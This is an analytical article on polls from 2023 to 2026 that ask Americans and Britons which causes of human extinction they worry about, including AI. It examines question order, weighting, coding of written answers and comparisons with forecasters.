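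Averaging the two polls gives steadier estimates. About 16% of people under 30 chose AI, compared with 10% of those aged 65 and over, a gap only slightly larger than its margin of error. Republicans were about three points ahead of Democrats, well within the margin of error. Independents chose AI more often, at 17% or 18%, compared with 10% or 11% of Democrats. Men and women chose AI almost equally often in both polls.

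YouGov does not appear to have published a wave of the three-choice question in 2026, but it has continued to ask about AI separately. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned about this, up from 42% in 2023. The figure for conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* the same month. A new wave of the three-choice question could show whether American liberals now put AI ahead of threats such as pandemics and asteroids, or have become more worried about AI without changing their three choices.

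## YouGov's ratings of nine causes of extinction in April 2023

The three-choice question doesn't measure how people view the threats they leave out. In April 2023, YouGov instead asked Americans about each of nine possible causes of human extinction. AI ranked fifth for concern, with 46% at least somewhat concerned that it would end the human race, and seventh for likelihood, with 44% calling that outcome at least somewhat likely.

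### Two polls in nine days

The 46% figure first came from a larger and simpler poll, in which YouGov put three questions to 20,810 American adults on 3 April. The first was whether AI would become more intelligent than people. 57% thought this likely and another 6% thought it had already happened, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list kept by a research group. The second was about a six-month pause on some AI development. Respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause and citing "profound risks to society and humanity".

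Respondents then said how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 23% not very concerned and 17% not at all concerned, while 13% weren't sure.

The poll drew criticism in the press and on social media. People who have just read about profound risks to humanity may be more likely to say they are concerned. The last question was also worded as if AI could end the human race, and respondents had no way to reject the idea outright.

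YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April to address these objections. It first asked how likely the human race was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years, and how concerned people were about that. It then asked about AI alongside eight other causes, drawn partly from people's answers to an earlier open-ended question. Respondents first rated how likely AI was to end humanity, and those who answered "impossible" skipped the question about concern. YouGov dropped the question about AI's intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the ratings.

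The result was almost identical, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. Another 10% thought it impossible for AI to end the human race and skipped the question about concern, so about 51% of those who answered it were concerned. Conjointly, a market research company, got similar results when it asked the question.

This is good evidence that the 46% did not depend on the first poll's lead-in, but weaker evidence that lead-ins make no difference. The second poll's margin of error of about 3 points could hide a small effect. The pollsters also made all the changes at once, and some may have cancelled out. Removing the talk of profound risks and letting people answer "impossible" should both have lowered concern, while opening with a series of questions about the end of the human race could have raised it.

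Separating these effects would have required assigning people at random to different versions of the questionnaire, which YouGov did only for the question about a pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the original wording and 60% when respondents also read what critics of the letter had said. Each version went to about 333 people, so these differences could easily be chance. But the original wording had drawn 69% support in the first poll, and a drop of eight points is somewhat more than chance would usually produce. The first poll came soon after the letter's release, so the news may have mattered more than the wording.

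### The nine causes on both scales

These are the shares who were at least somewhat concerned about each cause, and who thought it at least somewhat likely to end the human race:

| Cause | Concerned | Place (of 9) | Likely | Place (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | joint 1st | 70% | 1st |
| World war | 66% | joint 1st | 67% | 2nd |
| Pandemic | 53% | 3rd | 56% | 4th |
| Climate change | 52% | 4th | 53% | 5th |
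| AI | 46% | 5th | 44% | 7th |
| Act of God | 42% | 6th | 62% | 3rd |
| Asteroid impact | 37% | 7th | 50% | 6th |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 8th | 36% | 8th |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 9th | 25% | 9th |

YouGov's article on the poll omits the likelihood figures for a pandemic, climate change and an asteroid, so those three come from a radio station's summary, 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown*. The station's other six figures match the article, so these three are probably right too. AI ranks seventh of the nine causes whatever the three figures are, because the article puts it just above the two lowest.

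AI ranked two places higher on concern than on likelihood, though its share was nearly the same on both scales. It ranked higher because two causes that were above it on likelihood were below it on concern. An act of God dropped from 62% on likelihood to 42% on concern, and an asteroid dropped from 50% to 37%.

The asteroid's drop is easy to understand because the likelihood question had no time limit, so people could expect an asteroid to wipe out humanity eventually without being concerned about it now. The result for an act of God is harder to interpret. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, a post by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that respondents could have meant it literally or figuratively. Matthew Billet, a social psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, told the German broadcaster DW that some people understand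 the end of the world as a transformation that leads to a utopia. Someone who believed this and meant an act of God literally could call it likely without being concerned.

AI ranked fifth on concern, but its four-point lead over an act of God was about the same size as the margin of error on that gap, so the order of the two could be due to chance. AI trailed nuclear weapons by 20 points on concern, which is far too large a gap to be chance, and by 26 points on likelihood. If nuclear weapons and world war were counted as one danger, AI would rank fourth of eight on concern.

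AI Impacts also lists a poll from three weeks earlier in which AI ranked lower. The polling company Public First asked 2,052 Americans about seven dangers over the next 50 years. AI came sixth on worry, with 56% worried, and last on the risk of causing a breakdown in human civilisation, with 28% seeing a real risk. AI ranked higher on worry than on risk, as in YouGov's poll, but the gap between the two percentages was much larger, perhaps because people could worry about AI for many reasons besides the collapse of civilisation.

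### More concern about AI than about extinction

Before naming any causes, YouGov found that 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. This is lower than the 46% who were concerned about AI causing it, which is odd because anyone concerned about extinction from AI would seem to have reason to be concerned about extinction in general.

The 23-point difference between concern about extinction in general and concern about nuclear weapons is too large to be chance, though a three-point difference could be. All but 17% of respondents, or 83%, were concerned about at least one of the nine causes, so at least 40% of the sample must have been inconsistent, expressing concern about a particular cause of extinction without saying they were concerned about extinction itself.

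YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader event that includes it. Someone who thinks a train is more likely to be late because of snow than to be late at all has made this mistake. For extinction, the rule is

P(extinction caused by AI) ≤ P(extinction from any cause),

because every case on the left is also a case on the right. On YouGov's reading, mentioning a possible cause makes people readier to say that they are concerned, even when those who think the cause impossible never see the question.

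This reading is hard to support because the rule applies to probabilities, and YouGov compared levels of concern. The published likelihood figures don't clearly break the rule either. Of the respondents, 51% thought extinction at least somewhat likely within the next thousand years, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons. But the nuclear question had no time limit, so it is fairer to compare it with the longest period YouGov offered. According to 98 Rock, 18% thought humanity would still be here in a million years, so 70% could have expected extinction by then.

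Question order could also explain the result. Everyone answered the general question first, when they may not have had nuclear war or a pandemic in mind. By the time they rated AI, they had already answered several questions about the end of humanity. YouGov could have tested this by asking half the sample the general question last. If general concern rose to 66% or more in that half, the first answers were probably low because people hadn't yet thought of the causes. If it stayed near 43%, the case for a conjunction fallacy would be much stronger.

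The general question also came with time periods of up to a million years. Respondents who had just considered such a distant future may have pictured humanity dying out long after everyone now alive is gone, which is not very frightening. The questions about particular causes did not prompt people to think that far ahead.

A simpler possibility is that people reported how they felt about the cause and paid less attention to whether it would lead to extinction. Someone who dreads nuclear war might answer "very concerned" while expecting many people to survive it. This would explain why concern about nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics, climate change and AI, all of which were in the news, was above the general figure, while concern about asteroids, infertility and aliens was below it. Only 25% were concerned about an alien invasion, even though films have made one easy to picture. Naming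 a cause evidently isn't enough to raise concern above the general level, and whether people already worry about that cause may matter more.

A similar pattern appears across separate surveys. In February and March 2026, YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That is less than the 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives who were concerned about AI itself that September, even though AI is a technology. Different people answered the two surveys, so question order within a single poll can't explain the difference. But the surveys were half a year apart, and concern about AI may have grown in between.

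### Age and use of AI

In the second April 2023 poll, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, twice the 30% among those aged 65 and over. Even if each group had only about 200 people, the margin of error on that 30-point gap would be around 12 points, too small to explain the difference.

The age gap was about as large for climate change, asteroids, alien invasion, an act of God and an inability to have children as it was for AI. There was no gap for nuclear weapons or world war. AI was therefore much closer to the top among young people. If about 66% of each age group was concerned about nuclear weapons, concern about AI was about 6 points lower among people under 30 and 36 points lower among those aged 65 and over.

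Part of the explanation is that younger people more often expected extinction soon. Of those under 30, 30% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a decade, compared with 13% of the oldest group, though the gap was smaller for longer periods. But the gap in concern about extinction in general was wider, with 62% of those under 30 concerned, compared with 29% of the oldest group. Older people may feel less concerned about a disaster they don't expect to live to see.

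Concern about AI was also higher among people who used it often. Of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%, so frequent users were not simply more anxious in general.

This doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid of it. Frequent users were probably younger, and YouGov did not report the difference within each age group. Non-users may also have been more likely to have no opinion. On the question about a pause, frequent users were much less likely than Americans overall to be unsure, more likely to oppose a pause, and at least as likely to support one. Knowledge of AI was still associated with concern in late 2024, when YouGov found that 36% of Americans, and 49% of those who said they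 knew a great deal about AI, were concerned about AI ending the human race, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing trade publication.

### What "concerned" measures

As Rethink Priorities objected, the word "concerned" mixes probability, severity and anxiety. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very improbable could answer "very concerned" because it would be terrible, while someone who thinks it quite probable might answer "not very concerned" because they rarely think about it.

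Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves or society. It estimated that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The question covered every negative effect, including lost jobs, so even fewer people could have been worrying a lot about extinction. The 46% in YouGov's polls therefore includes many people who said they were concerned when asked but otherwise gave the subject little thought.

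The likelihood ratings in YouGov's second poll partly answer the objection. If respondents had rated only how bad extinction would be, all nine causes should have scored about the same, because extinction is equally final whatever causes it. Instead, concern ranged from 25% to 66%, and for seven of the nine causes it was within five points of the share who thought the cause likely. For AI, 17% thought extinction very likely and 27% somewhat likely, while 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

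The order of the questions may explain some of this agreement. The concern question followed the likelihood question, and a person who has just called something "somewhat likely" may answer "somewhat concerned" to be consistent. The large difference for an act of God shows that people could still answer the two questions differently when they had a reason to.

YouGov's question about likelihood was also ambiguous because it set no time limit. Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, only half the share who had called it at least somewhat likely in YouGov's poll. YouGov's respondents also seem to have been quick to call an outcome "somewhat likely", since a quarter of them rated extinction by aliens at least that likely.

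*US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (AI Impacts, 2023) calls survey results on extinction risk "striking but misleading", noting that the median estimate of the risk from AI by about 2100 was 1% in one poll and 15% in another. It argues that people's true estimate must be much lower than 15%, because they consider several other risks bigger. That doesn't quite follow, since a person could put AI at 15% and nuclear war at 30%. But a fifteenfold difference between two polls of the same public in the same year is a good reason to trust the order of YouGov's nine causes more than their percentages.

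## Rethink Priorities' single-choice question in April 2023

Later the same month, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list of five threats, whereas YouGov had let respondents call all nine of its causes likely. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 42% of adults would pick nuclear war and 4% would pick AI, which came last.

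### From 2,444 volunteers to an estimate for all adults

Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific and described the survey only as "A survey about current attitudes", so nobody could sign up because of a special interest in AI. The survey took about five minutes and paid £0.75. Of the 2,523 people recruited, 2,444 completed it and passed two attention checks, which catch respondents who aren't reading the questions. Rethink Priorities set no quotas, so the sample could easily have had too many graduates or too few Republicans.

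To correct for this, Elsey and Moss used multilevel regression and poststratification, a method that pollsters also use to predict elections from unrepresentative samples. It has four steps:

1. Fit a statistical model of how answers vary with age, sex, race, education, income, party and state. Few respondents will be, say, graduates over 65 in Wyoming, so the model pulls its estimate for them towards the answers of similar people.
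2. Use the model to predict the answers of every combination of traits, including combinations that nobody in the sample had.
3. Find out how many American adults have each combination. Elsey and Moss took these numbers from a 2020 Census Bureau survey and used a large election study to estimate party, which the Census Bureau doesn't ask about.
4. Average the predictions, counting each combination in proportion to its numbers in the population.

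A simplified case with party alone shows the size of the correction. Suppose that two thirds of a sample are Democrats, of whom 3% choose AI, and one third are Republicans, of whom 6% do. The sample's share for AI is

(2/3 × 3%) + (1/3 × 6%) = 4%.

If the two parties are equally large in the population, the corrected share choosing AI is 4.5%. Even a badly unbalanced sample gives nearly the right share, because few people in either party choose AI. The same imbalance would distort the climate change figure much more, because the parties disagree strongly about it.

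AI Impacts cautions that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda and may decide whether to release a survey after seeing its results. Rethink Priorities does work on AI risk, but it would have had little reason to publish a figure of 4% if it wanted to make public alarm look widespread.

### Nuclear war first, AI last of five

An estimated 42% chose nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% an asteroid impact, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. The climate change and asteroid figures come from a table a reader posted under the report, and they fit the order Elsey and Moss describe.

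These shares add up to 90%. Rounding could account for at most two or three points of the missing 10%, so at least 7% of adults gave none of the five answers, which is more than chose AI. Including them probably wouldn't change AI's rank. To tie with a pandemic, AI would have needed to gain four points more from this group than a pandemic did. That is about 40% of the group, even if nobody in it chose a pandemic.

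AI's last place is also unlikely to be due to chance. Its 4% share corresponds to about 100 of the 2,444 respondents, and the 8% share for a pandemic to about 200. By the simple formula, the margin of error on this four-point gap is about 1.4 points. The order of asteroids and pandemics is much less certain, because they are one point apart with a margin of about 1.6.

The order of the questions should, if anything, have raised AI's share. Respondents judged how likely AI was to make humans extinct before they saw the list of causes, so AI would have been fresh in their minds. If the list had come first, the share might have been even lower than 4%.

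An estimated 67% of people thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than humans. But 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected more harm than good. Evidently, many of the people who expected very intelligent AI didn't expect a disaster.

### Party, sex and the choice of climate change

About 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans chose AI. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to choose climate change and less likely to choose nuclear war, with independents in between. Elsey and Moss suggest that some Republicans chose AI instead of climate change.

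This could explain the whole difference without Republicans being any more worried about AI. Suppose people who don't choose climate change are equally likely to choose AI whatever their party. AI's share would then be twice as high among Republicans if, for example, 10% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats chose climate change, since that would leave 90% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats choosing something else. The parties were about this far apart on climate change in YouGov's August 2025 poll, though respondents there had three choices.

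The three-point difference over AI is also small enough to need some caution. If the sample had 1,200 Democrats and 400 Republicans, the margin of error on the difference would be about 2.5 points, and rounding could have inflated it by as much as one point.

Men differed from women in much the same way as Republicans differed from Democrats. Women were also more doubtful that AI would become more intelligent than people, but more supportive of pausing AI research and of federal regulation. This suggests that people can want the government to regulate AI without considering it the most likely cause of extinction.

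In a comment under the report, Elsey offered another explanation for the party differences. Some people might have been signalling what they thought everyone should worry about, or choosing what a "good person" on their side was supposed to choose, rather than judging which cause was most likely. This is plausible for climate change, which had long divided the parties. If it is right, the single-choice format probably put AI at a disadvantage, because AI was not a similarly partisan issue in April 2023 and people who used their only choice to make a political point could not also choose AI.

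### Extinction from AI within 10 and 50 years

Rethink Priorities also asked the same respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction. An estimated 9% of adults thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. For both periods, the most common answer was "not at all likely". Older people were more likely than younger people to give this answer.

Most people who thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely did not name AI as the most likely cause in the single-choice question. While 22% of adults thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, only 4% chose AI from the list. Even if all of the 4% were also among the 22%, that leaves 18% of adults, or at least four in five of those who thought it at least moderately likely, who did not choose AI. More than half of those who thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years did not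 choose AI either.

Rethink Priorities didn't ask for the same ratings of nuclear war or climate change, so we can't use the 22% to rank AI against them. It is also hard to know what probability people meant by "moderately likely", since one person might have meant 10% and another 50%.

Comparing threats may affect how people rate AI by itself. According to AI Impacts, some respondents to Public First's March 2023 poll put the risk of extinction from AI within a hundred years below 1%. The most common reason, given by 53% of them, was that other causes such as climate change or nuclear war were more likely to destroy civilisation. That doesn't justify such a low figure, since a danger can be less likely than nuclear war and still have much more than a 1% chance of happening. These respondents may have ranked the threats instead of estimating a probability, as the pollsters wanted.

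Some respondents may have hidden their beliefs, either denying that they expected extinction from AI for fear of seeming unhinged or claiming to expect it for fear of seeming naive. They had less reason to hide what they thought other people believed, so Rethink Priorities also asked them to estimate the proportion of Americans who considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years.

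Respondents answered in bands such as 0–10%, and Elsey and Moss fitted a smooth curve to the answers to estimate an average. The mean guess was 18% and the median was 13%, both above the 9% who held this view themselves. The gap could mean that some people had understated their own fears, but Elsey and Moss point out that people may also have overestimated how worried others were, or found the question unfamiliar. News coverage of AI that spring could also have given people an exaggerated idea of how many Americans expected a catastrophe. Even if the true figure were 18%, most Americans would still not have thought extinction from AI moderately likely within a decade.

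In the survey, people's daily worry about AI was more closely associated with expecting it to do net harm than with expecting it to cause extinction. Elsey and Moss suggest that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than human extinction, though they add that the question about good and harm may have captured every kind of concern at once. Either way, daily worry about AI is a poor measure of how many people think it could end humanity.

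### The comparison with Metaculus forecasts

One reader of the report was struck by how much the public's views differed from those of the "rationalist" and "effective altruist" communities, where many people take extinction risk from AI seriously. The reader mostly used Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), a set of questions on a website where volunteers forecast future events, to represent those communities' views. The asteroid figure came from Toby Ord, a philosopher who has estimated the risks to humanity's survival.

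| Threat | Public: share choosing it as most likely | Forecast: chance that it is the cause, if a catastrophe occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 42% | 31% |
| Climate change | 27% | 7% |
| Asteroid impact | 9% | about 0% |
| Pandemic | 8% | 14% natural, 28% engineered |
| AI | 4% | 46% |

Another commenter objected that the two columns were not "apples to apples". The reader who had made the table thought them fairly comparable, because the forecasts were conditional on a catastrophe occurring. Elsey replied that it still wasn't right to compare the raw numbers. The public's column shows the percentage of people who chose each threat, while the other shows forecasters' probabilities. If every American thought nuclear war slightly more likely than AI to cause extinction, AI's share would be 0%, however dangerous they considered AI. Similarly, if every forecaster gave AI 46% and nuclear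 war 31%, AI's share of their first choices would be 100%.

Elsey noted that the outcomes also differ. Rethink Priorities asked about extinction, while Metaculus defined a global catastrophe as the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. A nuclear war could easily meet that definition and still leave billions of survivors.

It would be a mistake, too, to read the 46% as the forecasters' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. They were forecasting the cause on the assumption that some catastrophe happened. If the chance of any catastrophe were 20%, the chance of one caused by AI would be

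0.20 × 0.46 = 0.092,

or about 9%.

Elsey thought the order of the threats might still reveal a real difference, since AI came first among the forecasters and last among the public. Climate change also ranked much higher with the public. But AI's lead among the forecasters was less secure than it appears in the table. The forecasts add up to about 126%, when they should total no more than 100% if each catastrophe has one main cause. Each forecast came from a separate question, and different people could answer each one. The two kinds of pandemic, which were a single item on the public's list, together reach 42%, only four points behind AI.

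The Metaculus forecasts also changed later, to 25% for AI, 22% for nuclear war and 10% for climate change. The range for nuclear war is 12% to 38%, so AI's three-point lead is slight. The public and the forecasters still appear to rank AI very differently, but the 42-point difference in the reader's table doesn't measure how far apart they are.

### What "last of five" means

Elsey also said that AI could have ranked higher if people had rated every threat, since it might have been many people's second choice. The survey doesn't rule this out. At least 18% of people took extinction from AI seriously but chose another answer, which makes Elsey's suggestion more plausible, though any of them could have ranked AI third or fourth instead of second.

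YouGov's ratings from the same month come close to the test Elsey had in mind, and they don't support ranking AI much higher. Americans rated AI less likely to end humanity than the other four threats on Rethink Priorities' list (nuclear weapons, a pandemic, climate change and an asteroid impact), so it came last of the five in both surveys. But AI was much closer to the others in YouGov's poll, where 44% called it at least somewhat likely to end humanity, compared with 50% for an asteroid and 70% for nuclear weapons. In Rethink Priorities' survey, people chose nuclear war about ten times as often as AI.

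The single-choice format therefore seems to have exaggerated the gap between AI and the leading threats more than it lowered AI's rank. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), a press release from that September, put the result under the heading "AI ranks low among other perceived existential threats to humanity", which fairly describes the order. AI Impacts went further the same month and wrote that people see AI as "relatively unimportant" when pollsters ask about it alongside other specific threats. The 4% is weak evidence for that conclusion because it counts only first choices.

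AI's last place also depends on which threats were on the list. The other four were all familiar dangers, and the list included nothing like alien invasion or global infertility, which ranked below AI in YouGov's poll. Adding either one might have moved AI out of last place even if no more people had chosen it.

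## Causes of extinction people name without a list

When a survey has no list, the pollster's choice of threats can't affect where AI ranks. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down likely causes of human extinction, and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. That is about half the 17% who had chosen it from YouGov's list a year earlier. In much smaller US surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, 7% of respondents named AI in December 2022 and 34% did in 2026.

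### How a language model and a human coder sorted the answers

Elsey and Moss recruited people through Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024 and paid them £0.30 for about two minutes' work. They asked people to name the three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years, and didn't reveal the subject until people had opened the survey. Of the 1,496 who started, they excluded four for failing an attention check, 35 for living in Northern Ireland and five for giving nonsensical or blank answers. They weighted the rest by age, gender, ethnicity, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election.

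Written answers take much longer to process than ticks on a list, and Rethink Priorities had already decided against putting this question in a larger survey because of the time and cost. To speed up the work, Elsey and Moss used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The sorting had three steps:

1. The model assigned each distinct answer to one of 18 kinds of threat, to "other" or to nonsense, and rated how well it fitted.
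2. The model received the answer again, with the category and its definition, and judged whether the category was right.
3. A human coder went through the answers, sorted by category and by the model's ratings, and confirmed or changed each category.

Elsey and Moss thought the model's choices were very good but had not formally measured its accuracy. A coder who sees the model's choice first may also accept it in a borderline case that they would have classified differently on their own. This bias matters little for an answer such as "robots", which hardly fits any category but AI.

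The figures depend on how the categories were defined. Nuclear war shared a category with chemical weapons and other weapons of mass destruction, while "world war" went into a separate category for war and mass violence. Rising sea levels counted as climate change, but hurricanes counted as natural disasters and drought went with famine. Someone who wrote "hurricanes" because they were worried about global warming therefore added nothing to the climate change figure. "Disease" counted as a pandemic unless the respondent blamed an experiment or bioterrorism, which had their own category.

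### Whether war or climate change comes first

These are the estimated shares of British adults who would name each cause, first with the categories kept apart and then with related ones combined:

| Cause | Kept apart | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 65%, with other environmental problems |
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | 42% | 75%, with war in general |
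| Pandemics | 37% | 37% |
| Cosmic events, such as asteroids | 25% | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% | 10% |
| AI | 9% | 9% |

Climate change leads nuclear weapons by 16 points when the categories are separate. When Elsey and Moss group nuclear weapons with war in general, that group leads even the combined environmental category by 10 points. The leading threat therefore depends on how the coders group the same answers.

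The combined figure for war is so high because few people wrote both "nuclear war" and "war". Elsey and Moss compared the answers with 1,000 shuffled versions of the data that kept the total for each cause and the number of causes per person. The two kinds of war appeared together less often in the real answers than in the shuffled ones, probably because people who had written one felt they had covered the other. At least 33% of people must have named war in general (the combined 75% minus the 42% for nuclear war), but fewer than the 37% who named pandemics, which came third.

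The combined category is better for comparing these results with YouGov's. YouGov's list has nuclear war but no other kind of war, so a person afraid of a third world war would probably tick nuclear war. With the categories combined, war comes first in both surveys.

Combining categories changes AI's rank but not its share. Elsey and Moss kept the categories separate, and at least six, including war in general, ranked above AI, so it was at best seventh of 18. Combining the war and environmental categories makes it at best sixth of 16. The one-point gap between AI and natural disasters is within the margin of error, which is about 2 points even before allowing for weighting.

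Elsey and Moss found that the order of the leading threats was remarkably close to the order in YouGov's 2023 poll. They list asteroids at 20% in that poll, with AI and the bees dying out tied at 17%. If their list omits nothing that ranked above AI, AI was joint fifth of eleven in YouGov's poll, slightly higher than the sixth place that seemed likely from YouGov's own article.

### Who named AI

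A rate of 9% would mean that only about 130 of the 1,452 respondents named AI, which leaves few people to compare. Men tended to name it more often than women, but Elsey and Moss say there may be no real difference. Education made no clear difference either. Compared with white respondents, people from ethnic groups other than white and Asian named climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics less often and tended to name AI more often.

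The patterns were clearer for the leading threats. Men were more likely than women to name nuclear weapons and less likely to name climate change. Older people were also less likely to name climate change. Elsey and Moss's statistical model implies that if 58% of people at one age named it, about 51% of otherwise similar people 20 years older would.

Reform UK voters tended to be the most likely to name AI. This surprised Elsey and Moss, because Reform had not raised concerns about AI in its manifesto. They advise caution, which is reasonable because the sample probably included few Reform voters. Reform won about 14% of the vote in July 2024 on a turnout of about 60%, so a representative sample of this size would include at most about 125 of its voters. If they named AI at the national rate, about 11 of them would do so.

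Elsey and Moss suggest, as they had for Republicans, that Reform voters had more room for AI because they were much less likely to name climate change. This is less convincing when people have three answers instead of one. Respondents gave about 2.9 answers each, of which climate change made up 0.58 and AI 0.09, so AI accounted for about 4% of the answers that weren't climate change. If Reform voters had never named climate change and had spread the extra answers like everyone else, AI would have gained

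0.58 × 0.04 ≈ 0.023,

or about 2 points. To explain a larger difference, the extra answers would have to go disproportionately to AI. This could happen, since people who have already written "nuclear war" and "pandemic" must think of something less obvious. Elsey and Moss propose asking people to rate every threat instead. If Reform voters still gave AI a higher rating than other voters did, the lack of competition from climate change could not be the reason.

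### What happened after people saw the news

The Existential Risk Observatory had been using a similar question since December 2022, originally to test whether news coverage changes people's minds. Alexia Georgiadis ran the first study for the organisation, and Otto (2023) describes the results in *Paper Summary*. The study split 500 participants, recruited through Prolific, between ten surveys of 50. Seven surveys used English-language items and three used Dutch newspaper articles, which implies about 350 American and 150 Dutch participants.

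Participants listed three events that could cause human extinction within a century, from most to least probable, and estimated the chance that AI would do so. They then watched a video or read an article about the danger from AI and answered again. These included a CNN report about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTube star PewDiePie and an opinion piece from *The Washington Post*.

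Before being shown any material, about 7% of the American participants and 11% of the Dutch named AI as a cause of extinction. Because there were so few Dutch participants, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 6 points, and the two countries may not have differed.

Afterwards, an average of 40% of participants (26% to 64%, depending on the item) either named AI for the first time or moved it higher in their list. These participants all had AI among their three answers by then, so the share naming it must have risen from about 8% to at least 40%. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI also rose, from 13.5% to 20.3%.

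These are large effects for one article or video, but the study probably overstates them. People had answered the same questions minutes earlier, and many could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The study had no comparison group that read about something else, which would have shown how much of the change came from these two things. Georgiadis also did not survey participants again later to see whether the effect lasted.

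The Observatory repeated the study in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items. It reported that AI became more prominent in the lists of 52% of those who saw a piece from *The Economist*, compared with around 30% for two items from Fox News. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more influence, since more than 80% of participants placed some trust in *The Economist* and only 55% to 62% did in Fox News. But the items also differed in content, and one of the Fox items was a video about the White House's response to concerns about AI. The first study's results also raise doubts about the trust explanation. A commenter on Otto's summary pointed out that the speaker's reputation could not fully explain them, because the CNN video worked well while a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects.

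### The American series up to 2026

The answers that people gave before seeing any news became the start of a series:

| Fieldwork | Americans surveyed | Named AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | about 350 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 350 | 12% |
| April 2024 | about 300 | 15% |
| December 2025 | about 300 | 24% |
| 2026, in or after the summer | about 300 | 34% |

The rise over the whole period is far too large to be due to chance. Only the increase from 12% to 15% is within its margin of error, which is about 5 points. The Observatory links the early 2023 increase to coverage of ChatGPT. At least 80% of participants in every April 2023 group had heard of ChatGPT. The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about AI systems behaving in unintended ways caused the 2026 increase.

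The Observatory also thinks the share may now be growing as fast as it did after ChatGPT's release, though it calls this speculative. The latest rise was 10 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so the true increase could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points. That range is too wide to compare the speed of this rise with the earlier one.

The level is less reliable than the trend. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of Rethink Priorities, warned in a comment on Otto's summary that Prolific's members are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Elsey and Moss used weighting to correct for such differences and describe this as an improvement on the Observatory's approach. The trend could also be misleading if Prolific's members had become interested in AI faster than other Americans.

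Two surveys of this kind can give very different results for Britain. According to *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, the Observatory found that 19% of people in the Netherlands and the UK were aware of the danger when the American figure was 15%. Elsey and Moss's figure for Britain at about the same time was 9%, less than half as high. If the Observatory questioned 300 Britons, the margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

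Coding could account for some of the gap, because the Observatory counts "computers" as AI. The Observatory's wording may also encourage people to include more speculative dangers, because it asks for events that "could potentially" lead to extinction, while Elsey and Moss asked for the causes most likely to do so. Weighting could have lowered Elsey and Moss's figure too. Nobody can tell how much each of these mattered without the Observatory's individual answers.

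### Not thinking of AI, or not wanting to look silly

Elsey and Moss offer two possible reasons why fewer Britons wrote down AI than had chosen it from YouGov's list. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. Listing AI removes that worry by showing that it is an acceptable answer.

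The number of answers each person gave can't explain AI's shortfall. Nine in ten of Elsey and Moss's respondents named exactly three causes, more than people usually choose from YouGov's list, and the extra answers should have raised AI's share along with those of other causes. For instance, 38% of respondents chose climate change in YouGov's poll, while 58% named it in Elsey and Moss's.

Timing might explain part of the gap between 17% and 9%, because YouGov ran its poll just after the CAIS statement and Elsey and Moss ran theirs 14 months later. AI's share on YouGov's list had fallen to 16% or less by August 2025. If it had already fallen by the summer of 2024, the list itself accounts for less of the gap. Elsey and Moss's respondents could also name war in general, famine or overpopulation, which YouGov didn't offer, and some who did might otherwise have named AI.

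The Observatory's first study offers some evidence that people find the danger plausible once someone mentions it. Before they saw any news, participants put the chance of extinction from AI at 13.5% on average, though only about 8% had named it. Even if everyone who named AI had put the chance at 100%, the other 92% must have averaged about

(13.5 − 8) ÷ 0.92 ≈ 6%.

Most people who left AI out of their three answers may therefore have given it some chance when asked directly, although a minority with very high estimates could have produced the same average. In a discussion under the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, its author also cautioned that many people would give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no risk of extinction from AI.

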